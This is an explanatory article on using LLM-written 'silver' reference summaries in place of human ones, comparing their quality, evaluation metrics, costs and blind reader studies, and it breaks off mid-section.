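# Reference summaries written by large language models: quality, cost and failures compared with human annotators

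## What silver summaries are and what they are used for

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer to produce a short text that carries the main content of a longer one. Researchers need examples of good summaries to train and score summarization systems. Each example, called a reference summary, is paired with a source text and serves as the model answer. People used to write these references, but in recent years many researchers have used large language models (LLMs) instead. LLMs are neural networks trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions.

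A silver summary is a reference that a language model wrote, with little or no human correction, and that is used in place of a gold summary. A gold summary is one that a person wrote to serve as a reference, normally under written guidelines and with somebody checking the result. A silver summary is still silver after mechanical repairs. In *GUM-SAGE*, Lin and Zeldes (2025) had four LLMs summarize 165 English documents in one sentence each. They prompted a model again when its summary was too long and used a script to replace periods with semicolons when a model wrote several sentences, but they still called the results silver.

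Found references fit neither description. They are existing texts that researchers reuse as summaries, such as the highlights beside a news article. Researchers often count them as human or even gold references because people wrote them, although for a different purpose.

### Where the human references come from

Two of the most popular English news corpora consist of found references. CNN/DailyMail began as a reading test for machines. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. Both publishers add a few bullet points to their articles, and the team turned these into fill-in-the-blank questions by hiding one name or other entity at a time. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, changed the script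 to restore each article's bullets in their original order and treated them as a multi-sentence summary. This produced 286,817 training pairs, with articles averaging 766 words and summaries 53.

Highlights on a web page often don't form a coherent paragraph. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) shows a reference summary about a handbag in which the brand name Hermes appears only at the end, with no clear link to the rest.

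XSum takes its reference summaries from BBC articles. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, collected 226,711 articles from 2010 to 2017, each of which opens with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's author. They used that sentence, 23 words long on average, as the summary and the rest of the article as the source. The paper calls these sentences gold summaries. But a journalist expects readers to have read the introduction and doesn't need to repeat every fact from it in the body. The summary can therefore contain information missing from the source, which a system that uses only the source cannot reproduce.

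Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues call this kind of data "incidental supervision". The readers in their study rated both sets of references below the output of most systems.

Other corpora contain commissioned summaries. In 2003, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of shared evaluations, supplied four human summaries of about 100 words each for every one of 30 sets of news articles. For *GUMSum* (2023), Liu and Zeldes had students summarize 213 documents from 12 genres, from fiction to travel guides. The guidelines limited each summary to one full sentence of at most 380 characters, and a teaching assistant and the course instructor checked every summary. SummEval, which researchers use to test metrics, combines existing and commissioned summaries. Each of its 100 CNN/DailyMail articles has its original highlights and ten more summaries by crowd workers.

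A claim that an LLM "beats the human reference" may mean that readers preferred its text to a website's bullet points, or that it outperformed a writer who had been given instructions for the summary, which is a very different achievement.

### Why one text has many good summaries

Two careful people following the same guidelines will still write different summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, based a scoring method on these differences. They broke human summaries of the same news into units of content no bigger than a clause, then counted how many summaries expressed each unit. In one set of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four included the fact that two Libyans were accused, but only three dated the indictment to 1991. Four 100-word summaries contained about 34 to 40 distinct units and ten contained about 60, so extra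 writers kept adding content that the others had left out.

The counts also show how summaries with different content can be equally good. Suppose two facts appear in all four human summaries, four other facts appear in three of the four, and a new summary has room for four facts. The best summary includes both of the facts that appear in all four and any two of the others. There are six ways to choose those two, and by these counts the six resulting summaries are equally good.

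The same content can be worded in many ways. *References Matter* (2025) compared human summaries of the same texts in three corpora and found them more alike in grammatical pattern than in vocabulary or meaning. The GUMSum summaries were closer to one another than those in the other two corpora, probably because GUMSum has tight guidelines. A reference, gold or silver, is one of a range of acceptable summaries, and another summary can differ from it without being worse.

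### Three uses for silver summaries

The most direct use of silver summaries is to score other systems. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared each small model's output with summaries written by LLMs instead of the references that came with the news datasets. The paper's reasons were that the original references were poor and that an LLM can write hundreds of summaries in a few hours.

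Researchers can also use silver references to make a design choice before consulting gold summaries. *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization* (2025) estimates how much retrieved text to give a summarizer. Its method runs a panel of three LLMs on a random quarter of the dataset, pools their summaries, and applies minimum Bayes risk decoding, which favors the candidates most similar to the rest of the pool.

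A second use is training smaller models. *SumREN* (2022) deals with summarizing what a given person said in the news. Gold data for this task is expensive because annotators must find the statements before summarizing them. *SumREN* grouped each speaker's statements and prompted GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, to summarize them, which produced 10,457 "silver-standard" training examples.

Researchers also derive other labels from summaries, such as entity salience. An entity is any person, place or thing that a document mentions, and its salience is how central it is to the document. People disagree a lot when asked to rate salience directly. In *GUMsley*, Lin and Zeldes (2024) instead label an entity as salient if the human summary mentions it. Their later GUM-SAGE dataset turns this yes-or-no label into a scale by collecting five summaries per document and counting how many mention the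 entity. For a biography of Albert Einstein, all five summaries would name Einstein, some might name Niels Bohr, and probably none would name Einstein's uncle Jakob.

In the training portion of GUM-SAGE, one of the five summaries is written by a human (gold) and four by models (silver), while in the development and test portions all five are human. This difference matters to anyone who reuses the scores, as *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026) did to study how predictable the mentions of salient entities are. In the training documents, an entity scores 1 out of 5 if only the human writer included it and 4 if only the four models did.

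The harm a bad silver summary does depends on how it is used. If it is a scoring reference, correct systems lose points for departing from it. If it is training data, a model may learn to repeat its errors. If it is used for salience labels, clumsy wording is harmless, but systematically leaving out certain people or things is harmful.

### ROUGE and BERTScore

Scoring a summary against references requires a reference-based metric, which measures how closely the summary resembles them. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, is the usual choice. *References Matter* surveyed summarization papers at recent computational linguistics conferences and found that 79% of them used ROUGE.

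ROUGE counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, that a system's summary shares with the reference:

recall = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference

precision = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the system's summary

ROUGE-N = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last line is the F1 score, a kind of average that is high only when both precision and recall are high. As Nallapati and colleagues pointed out, recall alone would favor long summaries, since adding words can't lower it.

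Suppose the reference summary is "The council closed the old bridge on Monday" and a system writes "The council shut the bridge on Monday." The reference has eight words, the system's sentence has seven, and they share six ("the" twice, "council", "bridge", "on", "Monday"). Recall is therefore 6/8 and precision is 6/7, which gives a ROUGE-1 F1 score of 0.80. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words instead. The reference has seven pairs, the system's sentence has six, and they share three ("the council", "bridge on", "on Monday"), so the score is 0.46. ROUGE-L, a common variant, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. That series has six words here, so ROUGE-L is also 0.80. Papers usually multiply these scores by 100.

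Another system might write, "The council opened the old bridge on Monday." This is the opposite of what happened, yet the sentence shares seven of its eight words and five of its seven word pairs with the reference. Its ROUGE-1 is 0.88 and its ROUGE-2 is 0.71, both higher than the accurate sentence's scores.

BERTScore relies less on identical words than older overlap metrics do. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for this with the reference "people like foreign cars". Two older overlap metrics from machine translation score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the latter means nearly the same as the reference.

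BERTScore runs both texts through a neural language model such as BERT, which converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Words with similar uses get similar lists. The metric then pairs each word in the reference with the most similar word in the system's summary and averages these similarities to get recall. Matching each word in the summary to the reference in the same way gives precision, and the two combine into an F1 score as before. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so BERTScore also has a rescaled version in which zero is the average score of randomly paired sentences. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read and doesn't change the order of systems.

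Neither calculation uses the source text. If the reference is wrong about the bridge, a summary that repeats the mistake gains from it.

### From scores to rankings

Researchers mostly want to know which system is better, so they test a metric by checking whether it ranks systems in the same order as people do. To compute a system-level correlation, they have several systems summarize the same documents, and both people and the metric score the summaries. They then average each system's human scores and its metric scores, and correlate the two sets of averages across systems. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) describe this procedure in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, along with a summary-level one, which computes a correlation for each document and then averages the correlations.

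Imagine four systems with these averages:

| System | Human rating (1–5) | ROUGE-1 (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 38 |
| B | 4.1 | 41 |
| C | 3.6 | 35 |
| D | 3.0 | 30 |

Four systems make six pairs. The human and ROUGE rankings put five of these pairs in the same order and differ on A and B. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, here 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 when equal numbers of pairs agree and disagree.

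Ties need a small correction. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, use the version

τ = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + T) × (P + Q + U))

where P is the number of pairs in agreement, Q the number in disagreement, T the pairs that tie only on the metric and U those that tie only in the human ratings. If A and B had both scored 41 on ROUGE, tau would be 5 ÷ √(6 × 5), or 0.91.

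Tau is stricter than Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) compares a word-overlap metric with human judgment on 11 German-to-English translation systems, and reports a Pearson's correlation of 0.92 but a tau of 0.56. If there were no ties, that tau means the metric ranked 12 of the 55 pairs of systems in the wrong order.

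Even tau can make a metric look better than it is, because it counts every pair of systems equally. Systems A and D in the table are easy to tell apart, but a researcher with a new system usually has to compare two that are as close as A and B. Deutsch and colleagues found ROUGE far less reliable for such close pairs.

The same formula can compare two sets of references. Researchers rank the systems by ROUGE against gold summaries, then against silver ones, and compute tau between the two rankings. A high value means that the silver references would have led to the same choice of system, even if every individual score changed. Only human ratings can show whether readers would have made that choice.

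### Writing a reference and judging a summary

"LLM-based evaluation" can refer to two uses of an LLM. The LLM may write a reference summary, which a metric such as ROUGE then uses for scoring, or it may judge a finished summary, usually alongside the source text, and return a rating, a ranking or a list of errors. Dai and colleagues put metrics that measure similarity to a reference in one class and metrics that instruct an LLM to give a quality score in another. In the survey by *References Matter*, 66% of the uses of LLM judges involved no reference.

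The roles also fail in different ways. A silver reference is a fixed text that anyone can read, correct and reuse, and an error in it affects every system in the comparison. A judge makes a fresh decision about each summary, so its errors may affect only some systems. A model's ability to judge summaries therefore has to be tested separately from its ability to write them. Some evaluations combine the roles by giving a judge a silver reference to compare against. If the same model wrote the reference and acts as the judge, its preferences affect the score twice.

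## How one corpus was annotated, and what human and model summaries cost

GUM-SAGE contains gold and silver summaries of texts from the same corpus, written to the same length limit. Lin and Zeldes also published their prompt, the wage they paid and their commercial model bills, so readers can trace how the summaries were made and what they cost.

The texts come from GUM, an open English corpus in which linguists have marked by hand, among other things, every entity that a document mentions. Its documents average about 960 words and punctuation marks, and their 12 genres include academic writing, conversations and how-to articles. The corpus has 165 documents for training, 24 for development and 24 for testing. Every document already had one summary by an expert, so Lin and Zeldes needed four more for each.

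### Four models and a short prompt

For the training documents, the other four summaries came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. GPT-4o and Claude are large commercial models that researchers pay to use over the internet. Llama and Qwen are small open models, with roughly 3 and 7 billion parameters, that anyone can download and run. (A footnote in the paper links to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen instead, so it is unclear which one the team ran.)

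Lin and Zeldes gave all four models the same prompt, which contained an instruction to summarize the article in one sentence of no more than 380 characters, an example of the style, and then the document. The example came from the development set and matched the document's genre, so the prompt for a travel guide included a summary of another travel guide. They capped the output at 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) and left the other settings at their defaults.

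When a summary was too long, they asked the model to shorten it in the same session, so that the document was still available. Neither that step nor the semicolon script checked the facts, so a sentence that named the wrong person would have passed through unchanged.

### Twenty-four students with the full guidelines

Lin and Zeldes recruited 24 graduate students at Georgetown University, all native speakers of English, to summarize the development and test documents, and paid them $22 an hour. Each student summarized eight documents from different genres, which produced 192 summaries, or four for each of the 48 documents, in addition to the expert's.

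The students worked from the full GUM summary guidelines, which have general rules and rules for each genre, while the models' prompt contained only the length limit and the example. One of the authors then checked every student summary. Most followed the guidelines, but two faults recurred. Some students named a speaker they had identified from context, although the document never gave the name. Others used phrases such as "this reddit post" when the text didn't make clear that it was one. The author corrected these with as few changes as possible.

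The students who wrote the gold summaries had a human checker and much fuller instructions than the models, and they summarized different documents. If the silver summaries turned out worse, the short prompt could be as much the cause as the models.

### What the automatic checks measured

To check the silver summaries, Lin and Zeldes compared them with expert summaries of the same training documents. GPT-4o and Claude scored roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on ROUGE, which runs from 0 to 1, and did best in genres such as news and biography. They took this as a sign that the summaries were reliable enough for salience labels.

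They also compared the five summaries of each document with one another and found them similar in meaning but quite different in wording. To compare meaning, they represented each summary's content as a vector (a list of numbers) and computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The averages were about 0.7 to 0.8 in most genres but only 0.66 to 0.70 in fiction and conversation, where there is more room to disagree about what matters. Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording and is 1 for identical texts, was typically below 0.10.

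The similarity figures are weaker evidence of quality than they look. Five summaries make ten pairs, of which six compare two models' summaries and only four include the human summary. The average could be high because the models' summaries resemble each other, even if they all leave out something the expert thought important.

ROUGE does compare each model directly with the expert, but a score of 0.4 to 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how a second human writer would have scored against the same reference. Neither check uses the source document, so a silver summary that reversed a fact could still score well on both.

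### From summaries to salience scores

The next step was to work out which of a document's entities each summary mentioned. This is harder than searching for names, because a summary may call somebody "the physicist" where the document has "Einstein". Lin and Zeldes tried several methods:

- Matching words in the summary to words in the document was almost always right when it found a match (98% precision), but it found only 39% of the entities that the summaries mentioned.
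- Stanza, a language-processing toolkit with a model for working out which expressions refer to the same thing, found 82% of them, with 73% precision.
- GPT-4o found 71%, with 80% precision. In early trials it had missed many matches when it received all of a document's entities at once, so the team sent them in batches of 15 to 20.

They then trained a simple statistical model to combine the three with information such as the entity's type and its position in the document. The combination found 83% of the mentioned entities and kept the 98% precision. The team corrected the matches by hand for the development and test documents. In the training documents, an entity that all five summaries mention may still have too low a score because the matching missed it.

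About 14% of the entities in the corpus have a salience score of at least 1, meaning that at least one summary mentions them, and 2% have the top score of 5.

Lin and Zeldes then tested whether models could replace the human writers. They had models write five summaries of each test document, derived salience scores from them, and compared these with the scores from the five human summaries. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The scores from model-written summaries had a correlation of 0.54 with those from human summaries. When the team instead asked GPT-4o to pick out the salient entities and score them directly, with three scored documents as examples, the correlation was 0.25. A crude rule that gives higher scores to entities mentioned earlier reached 0.15.

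Some of that advantage comes from the matching. With Stanza as the only matcher, the model-written summaries reached 0.38. That is still well above 0.25, so summarizing first does seem to help. The rest of the gain, from 0.38 to 0.54, came from the combined matcher, which had learned from development documents that people corrected by hand.

The summaries have a less clear advantage on the other measures. The typical error in an entity's score was nearly the same, at 1.07 points with the combined matcher and 1.11 with GPT-4o's direct answers. The summary-based method also gave too many top scores. It gave a 5 to 76% of the entities that all five human writers had mentioned, but only 24% of its 5s were correct. For GPT-4o's direct answers, the figures were 32% and 55%.

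Lin and Zeldes attribute this to the leniency of their method. Another possible reason is that models agree on entities more often than people do, which would make a score of five out of five easier to reach. Either way, the order of the entities is more reliable than their scores.

### The price of one summary

GPT-4o's 165 summaries cost $0.90 and Claude's cost $3.34. Together that is $4.24 for 330 summaries, or about 1.3 cents each.

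Claude's summaries cost nearly four times as much as GPT-4o's, although Anthropic's rates at the time were only 20% higher for input and 50% higher for output. Requests to shorten summaries might explain the gap, since each one sends the document again, but the published bills give only totals.

Lin and Zeldes report the students' wage but not how long they took, so the cost of a human summary has to be estimated. The closest figure is from Zhang and colleagues, who hired freelance writers to summarize news articles in about 50 words. In a pilot, they estimated that one summary took 12 to 15 minutes, and they paid $4 for each. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* rounds this to 15 minutes. At $22 an hour, a 15-minute summary would cost $5.50, about 430 times the price of a silver summary.

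The result depends heavily on the assumed time:

| Minutes per summary | Cost at $22 an hour | Cost of 192 summaries | Human cost ÷ silver cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.83 | $352 | 140 |
| 10 | $3.67 | $704 | 290 |
| 12 | $4.40 | $845 | 340 |
| 15 | $5.50 | $1,056 | 430 |
| 20 | $7.33 | $1,408 | 570 |
| 30 | $11.00 | $2,112 | 860 |

Five minutes per summary is close to the minimum, since reading a document of this length takes about four. The students may well have needed more than 15 minutes for some texts, because they had guidelines to study and because academic articles and conversation transcripts are harder to condense than news. If students had also written the models' 660 summaries of the training documents, at 15 minutes each, those summaries would have cost $3,630.

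### Prices in late 2026

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now old, so their prices are a poor guide for a new project. The table below uses the standard rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list and Anthropic's *Pricing* page from November 2026, plus an earlier OpenAI list for GPT-6 Luna. Its figures are based on an assumed 1,500 tokens of input per summary (the document, instructions and example) and 100 tokens of output. At GPT-4o's old rates, the same token counts give 0.48 cents per summary, close to the 0.55 cents Lin and Zeldes paid.

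| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One summary | 660 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 1.6 cents | $10.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 0.8 cents | $5.28 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 0.4 cents | $2.64 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.02 cents | $0.13 |

The most expensive models in the table cost about as much per summary as the GUM-SAGE average, and the cheapest cost about a sixtieth of that. Prices for the most expensive models are also falling. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the previous version cost $10 and $50.

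Actual bills can be lower or higher than these figures. Anthropic charges half price for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer. But it also warns that its models from Opus 4.7 onward may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens, which could raise Fable's 1.6 cents to about 2.2.

Reasoning can add much more to the cost. Google's listed output price for its Gemini models includes "thinking tokens", which a model generates while working toward its answer. A thousand of these at $40 per million would add 4 cents to a summary that otherwise costs 1.6 cents. A researcher who wants one-sentence summaries should therefore check how much reasoning the model does by default.

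With the cheapest models, a 15-minute human summary costs more than 27,000 times as much as a silver one, up from 430 times, but switching to them saves only about another cent per summary. Price is also no guide to quality, so anyone who switches to a cheaper model has to test its summaries again.

### The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) estimates that LLM annotation is 100 to 1,000 times more cost-effective than human annotation, including by experts. The GUM-SAGE estimate falls inside that range, but Nahum and colleagues were collecting labels rather than summaries. Their annotators read a passage and a statement, decided whether the statement was factually consistent with the passage, and added a short explanation. Accepted assignments took three minutes on average, at most a quarter of the time that Zhang and colleagues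 estimated for a summary.

The team paid $572 for 1,200 labels from crowd workers, including two small pilots, or about 48 cents per label. Running one prompt cost about $4.50 with GPT-4 and $0.15 with PaLM 2, an older Google model. If each run covered the 640 examples in the test set, a crowd label cost about 70 times as much as one from GPT-4 and about 2,000 times as much as one from PaLM 2. Because the underlying figures vary so widely, the published range is best read as a rough order of magnitude. It also isn't based on a wage paid to experts, since two of the paper's authors did the expert annotation themselves.

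Reviewing the crowd workers' answers also took a lot of time. Nahum and colleagues read every answer and rejected 49.2% of them, often because the explanation was meaningless or copied from the text. They sent the rejected examples out again, in about five rounds. The $572 doesn't include the hours they spent on this. The crowd workers had met only minimal entry requirements, so we can learn little from the comparison about trained students with detailed guidelines.

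### Costs outside the price per summary

In GUM-SAGE, most of the spending on commercial models went to matching entities to summaries, which took 6,660 requests to GPT-4o and cost $40.14, more than nine times as much as generating the summaries. Human summaries need this step too. If the requests covered all five summaries of each training document, matching added about 5 cents per summary. Adding this to both sides would cut the ratio of human to model cost from about 430 to about 90 for a summary that takes a person 15 minutes to write. Researchers who only want references for ROUGE can skip the matching.

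Lin and Zeldes list no cost for Llama and Qwen because they ran these models themselves, but the hardware still costs money. Nahum and colleagues put the price of renting a suitable machine at about 10 cents per one-minute run of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their models only produced yes-or-no labels, so writing summaries would take longer, though the cost should still be small. Larger open models need much more hardware. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as one of its two reference writers, and notes that this model typically needs two Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

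Human checking changes the cost comparison most. If someone paid $22 an hour spends five minutes comparing each summary with its document, each check costs $1.83, about 140 times the price of generating a silver summary. A checked silver summary then costs about $1.85 and a checked human summary $7.33, about four times as much. Repeated peer-editing would raise the cost of human summaries further, while checking only a sample of the silver summaries would lower their average cost. Checking all 660 silver summaries in GUM-SAGE at this rate would have cost $1,210.

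## What readers prefer in blind comparisons

In a blind comparison, readers see a source text and several summaries of it in random order, without being told who or what wrote each one. They then score the summaries, rank them or pick a favorite. Between 2023 and 2026, some researchers using this method found human summaries clearly worse than those of language models, some found them about as good, and others found them clearly better. The human summaries in these studies range from website highlights to official summaries of European laws, which explains only part of the disagreement.

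### Website highlights and freelance writers

Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons, using the same model but different human summaries. The first used the references that come with CNN/DailyMail and XSum, for 100 articles from each. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful to its article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The strongest model was Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The raters called its XSum summaries faithful 97% of the time, but the XSum references 37% of the time. On CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 99% for the model and 84% for the references.

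Adding five XSum references to the prompt as examples reduced the share of faithful ratings for Instruct Davinci's summaries from 97% to 77%.

For the second comparison, the team chose 50 articles from each dataset and had three freelance writers summarize each one. Crowd workers rated 100 of these summaries on the same scales as before:

| Summaries | Rated faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
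| Original references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

Most of the model's lead disappeared once the human text came from people whose job was to write a summary.

Five new annotators and one of the writers then compared 100 pairs of summaries. The team matched the summaries' lengths because length can affect readers' ratings. Instruct Davinci kept exceeding its word limits, so the team asked it for 25 words and got 52 on average, against 53 from the freelancers. Overall, the annotators preferred the model's summaries and the freelancers' equally often.

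But the annotators hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, was only 0.07. Each annotator consistently preferred either the model's summaries or the freelancers'. The two styles differ a lot. The passages that Instruct Davinci copied from the article averaged about 12 words, and those the freelancers copied averaged about 2. The annotator who had also written summaries mostly used their own words, yet preferred the model's text 57% of the time. Because the annotators had opposite tastes, the even split shows that neither style was preferred overall, not that any one reader found the two equally good.

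### "Summarization is (almost) dead"

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, extended the comparison to five tasks: single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogue, computer code, and English news with Chinese summaries. They collected 50 texts for each task, all newer than the models' training data. For each task, two graduate students compared summaries two at a time and chose the better one overall. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the human references on all five tasks, and the team concluded that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary.

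Most of their human texts were found references, gathered in the same way as those in earlier datasets. One reference consists of three headlines joined by semicolons. A graduate student produced the Chinese references by correcting Google Translate versions of the English ones. The study therefore repeats Zhang and colleagues' first comparison on more kinds of text, but has no equivalent of their second.

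Pu and colleagues also had annotators mark factual errors in the summaries, and across the five tasks they found 151 in the human references and 43 in GPT-4's summaries. Some errors contradict the source ("intrinsic" errors), and others add something the source doesn't contain ("extrinsic" errors). Based on the percentages the team reports, about 107 of the human errors and 17 of GPT-4's were extrinsic, which leaves about 44 and 26 intrinsic errors. Most of the gap therefore comes from counting every addition as an error, whether or not it was true, but the human references also contradicted their sources more often.

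### Strict guidelines against a one-line prompt

*GUMSum* reached the opposite verdict in the same year, with human summaries written under much stricter rules. Besides keeping to one full sentence of at most 380 characters, a GUMSum summary must:

- replace reading the text, rather than tempt someone to read it
- give the participants, time, place and manner of events
- leave out distracting information
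- add nothing that is missing from the text, even if it is probably true
- keep the text's own words instead of using synonyms.

Other rules apply only to particular genres. For example, writers summarize fiction as if the events had really happened, and they can't call someone a vlogger unless that person mentions being one. The summary of one Reddit thread doesn't name Reddit or the film being discussed, because the thread doesn't name them.

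Twelve linguistics students each judged summaries of two documents, 24 documents in all. They first read the guidelines and wrote their own summary of each document. They then compared a human summary with summaries from GPT-3 and from smaller models trained for summarization. The students preferred the human summary in 83% of cases and also found it the best replacement for the text.

The students found only minor mistakes in the human-written summaries. One objected to the pronoun "she" for a vlogger who hadn't stated any pronouns. GPT-3 made more serious mistakes, such as saying that a speaker who mentioned retirement was attending a seminar about it.

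But the comparison put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. It was prompted for only a one-sentence summary, and its summaries averaged 138 characters against 272 for the human ones, which left less room for the names, times and places the guidelines require. The judges had also just practiced applying those guidelines. The comparison wasn't fully blind either, since the students recognized most of the human summaries as human. The 83% shows that people following a set of guidelines satisfy them better than a model that wasn't given them.

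### The same corpus with newer models

*References Matter* used the same corpus to compare human summaries with summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama and Qwen. The models received a short general prompt with the length limit and an example of the style. For each of 48 documents, three master's students in computational linguistics rated five summaries by people and four by models. They gave each summary four scores from 1 to 5 and picked one best and one worst summary per document. In the table, "consistency" means faithfulness to the source, and the human row is an average over the five human summaries.

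| Summaries | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Picked as best | Picked as worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% |
| Humans | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 | 9% | 10% |

The students picked a given human summary as best less often than any model's. Choosing at random among the nine summaries would give each one 11% of the "best" picks, and the human summaries fell slightly below that rate. They also got slightly fewer "worst" picks than expected by chance.

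According to the paper, the models' outputs typically scored higher than the human references. In the 16 comparisons between a model's score and the human average, the models scored higher in nine, humans scored higher in six, and one was a tie. The models' advantage was mostly in style. They won six of the eight comparisons on coherence and fluency, but only three of the eight on consistency and relevance.

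Summaries written to the same guidelines won easily in 2023 and roughly tied in 2025. By 2025 the models had improved, and they were given a length limit and an example. The raters had also changed, and they scored general qualities of a summary, whereas the 2023 raters compared it with guidelines they had just applied themselves. Neither study shows how much each of these changes contributed.

### "Summarization is not dead yet"

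Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested stronger models on harder texts, and human summaries won clearly. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, which the team used between March and May 2026. The texts came from five datasets:

- CNNSum has long excerpts from Chinese web novels.
- SciNews has research papers to summarize for general readers.
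- DiverseSumm has sets of ten news articles about one event.
- VISTA has recorded conference talks.
- EurLexSum has European Union laws in 24 languages.

The team recruited raters through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed a test that compared their scores with those of subject experts. For each of 1,820 sources, three raters judged six summaries, one written by a human and five by models. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness (whether it has the key information), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and then ranked all six from worst to best.

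In these rankings, the human summary placed above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness. GPT's and Claude's summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones on coherence. Only Gemini's differed significantly from the human summaries on conciseness.

Liu and colleagues' raters agreed with each other far more than those of Zhang and colleagues, with alphas between 0.70 and 0.84 for the separate scores. This is partly because Liu and colleagues admitted only people who scored like the experts and later dropped those whose scores drifted from the other raters'. The result reflects the judgment of trained raters with a shared standard, and casual readers might choose differently.

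**Other prompts.** The team repeated the evaluation on 120 texts to see whether the wording of the prompt had held the models back. These are the shares of comparisons that the human summary won:

| Prompt | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence instruction | 75% | 74% | 50% | 53% |
| Detailed instructions (main study) | 71% | 68% | 42% | 49% |
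| Detailed, listing key claims first | 66% | 65% | 42% | 54% |
| Detailed, correcting a first draft | 69% | 64% | 44% | 56% |

Better prompting took up to ten points off the human lead on faithfulness, but humans stayed ahead on both measures of content.

**Fresh human summaries.** The original references are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Liu and colleagues therefore had 81 crowd workers write 120 new summaries, 24 per dataset, from the same instructions as the models. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets, though only by 0.03 to 0.09 points. The team takes this as a sign that the models' exposure to the old references had hidden part of the lead. The new writers may also have written better summaries because their instructions were made for this task.

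These new summaries warrant caution, partly because the paper describes no check that the workers obeyed the ban on AI tools. The workers also had only two hours per text. The team wrote in its prompt for the novels that a text may exceed 100,000 Chinese characters. Reading that many at 300 characters a minute would take more than five hours. Raters who checked summaries of such long excerpts faced the same problem.

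Each of the five models also judged the summaries, over a larger set of 11,499 sources. The human summaries won 70% to 95% of these comparisons, excluding each model's verdicts on its own summaries. Including those verdicts narrowed the human lead on content but did not reverse it. The judges agreed with most human raters on which of two summaries was better in about 72% to 84% of cases, depending on the judge and the quality being assessed.

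**Vocabulary and structure.** Human summaries had a more varied vocabulary on all five datasets. They had a higher ratio of different words to total words. This ratio favors short texts, because long ones repeat more, and the human summaries were shorter. But they also scored higher when the ratio was calculated over 50 words at a time, which largely removes the effect of length. Their sentences had more complex grammar, and they followed the order of the source less closely than the models' summaries did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' simpler sentences help explain why raters found the models' summaries more coherent, but they didn't test this.

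### True facts from outside the source

Suppose a research paper mentions insulin without explaining it, and a journalist's summary adds that the pancreas produces it. The statement is true, but a source-only check counts it as an error because it isn't in the paper. An outside-knowledge check counts it as correct because other sources support it.

Liu and colleagues applied both kinds of check to the same summaries. They used four automatic tools, FaStFact, SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore, which each split a summary into small claims and look for evidence for each claim. The score, from 0 to 1, is roughly the share of claims that the evidence supports. When the evidence included both the source and web pages, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than model summaries.

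The team then turned off the web search:

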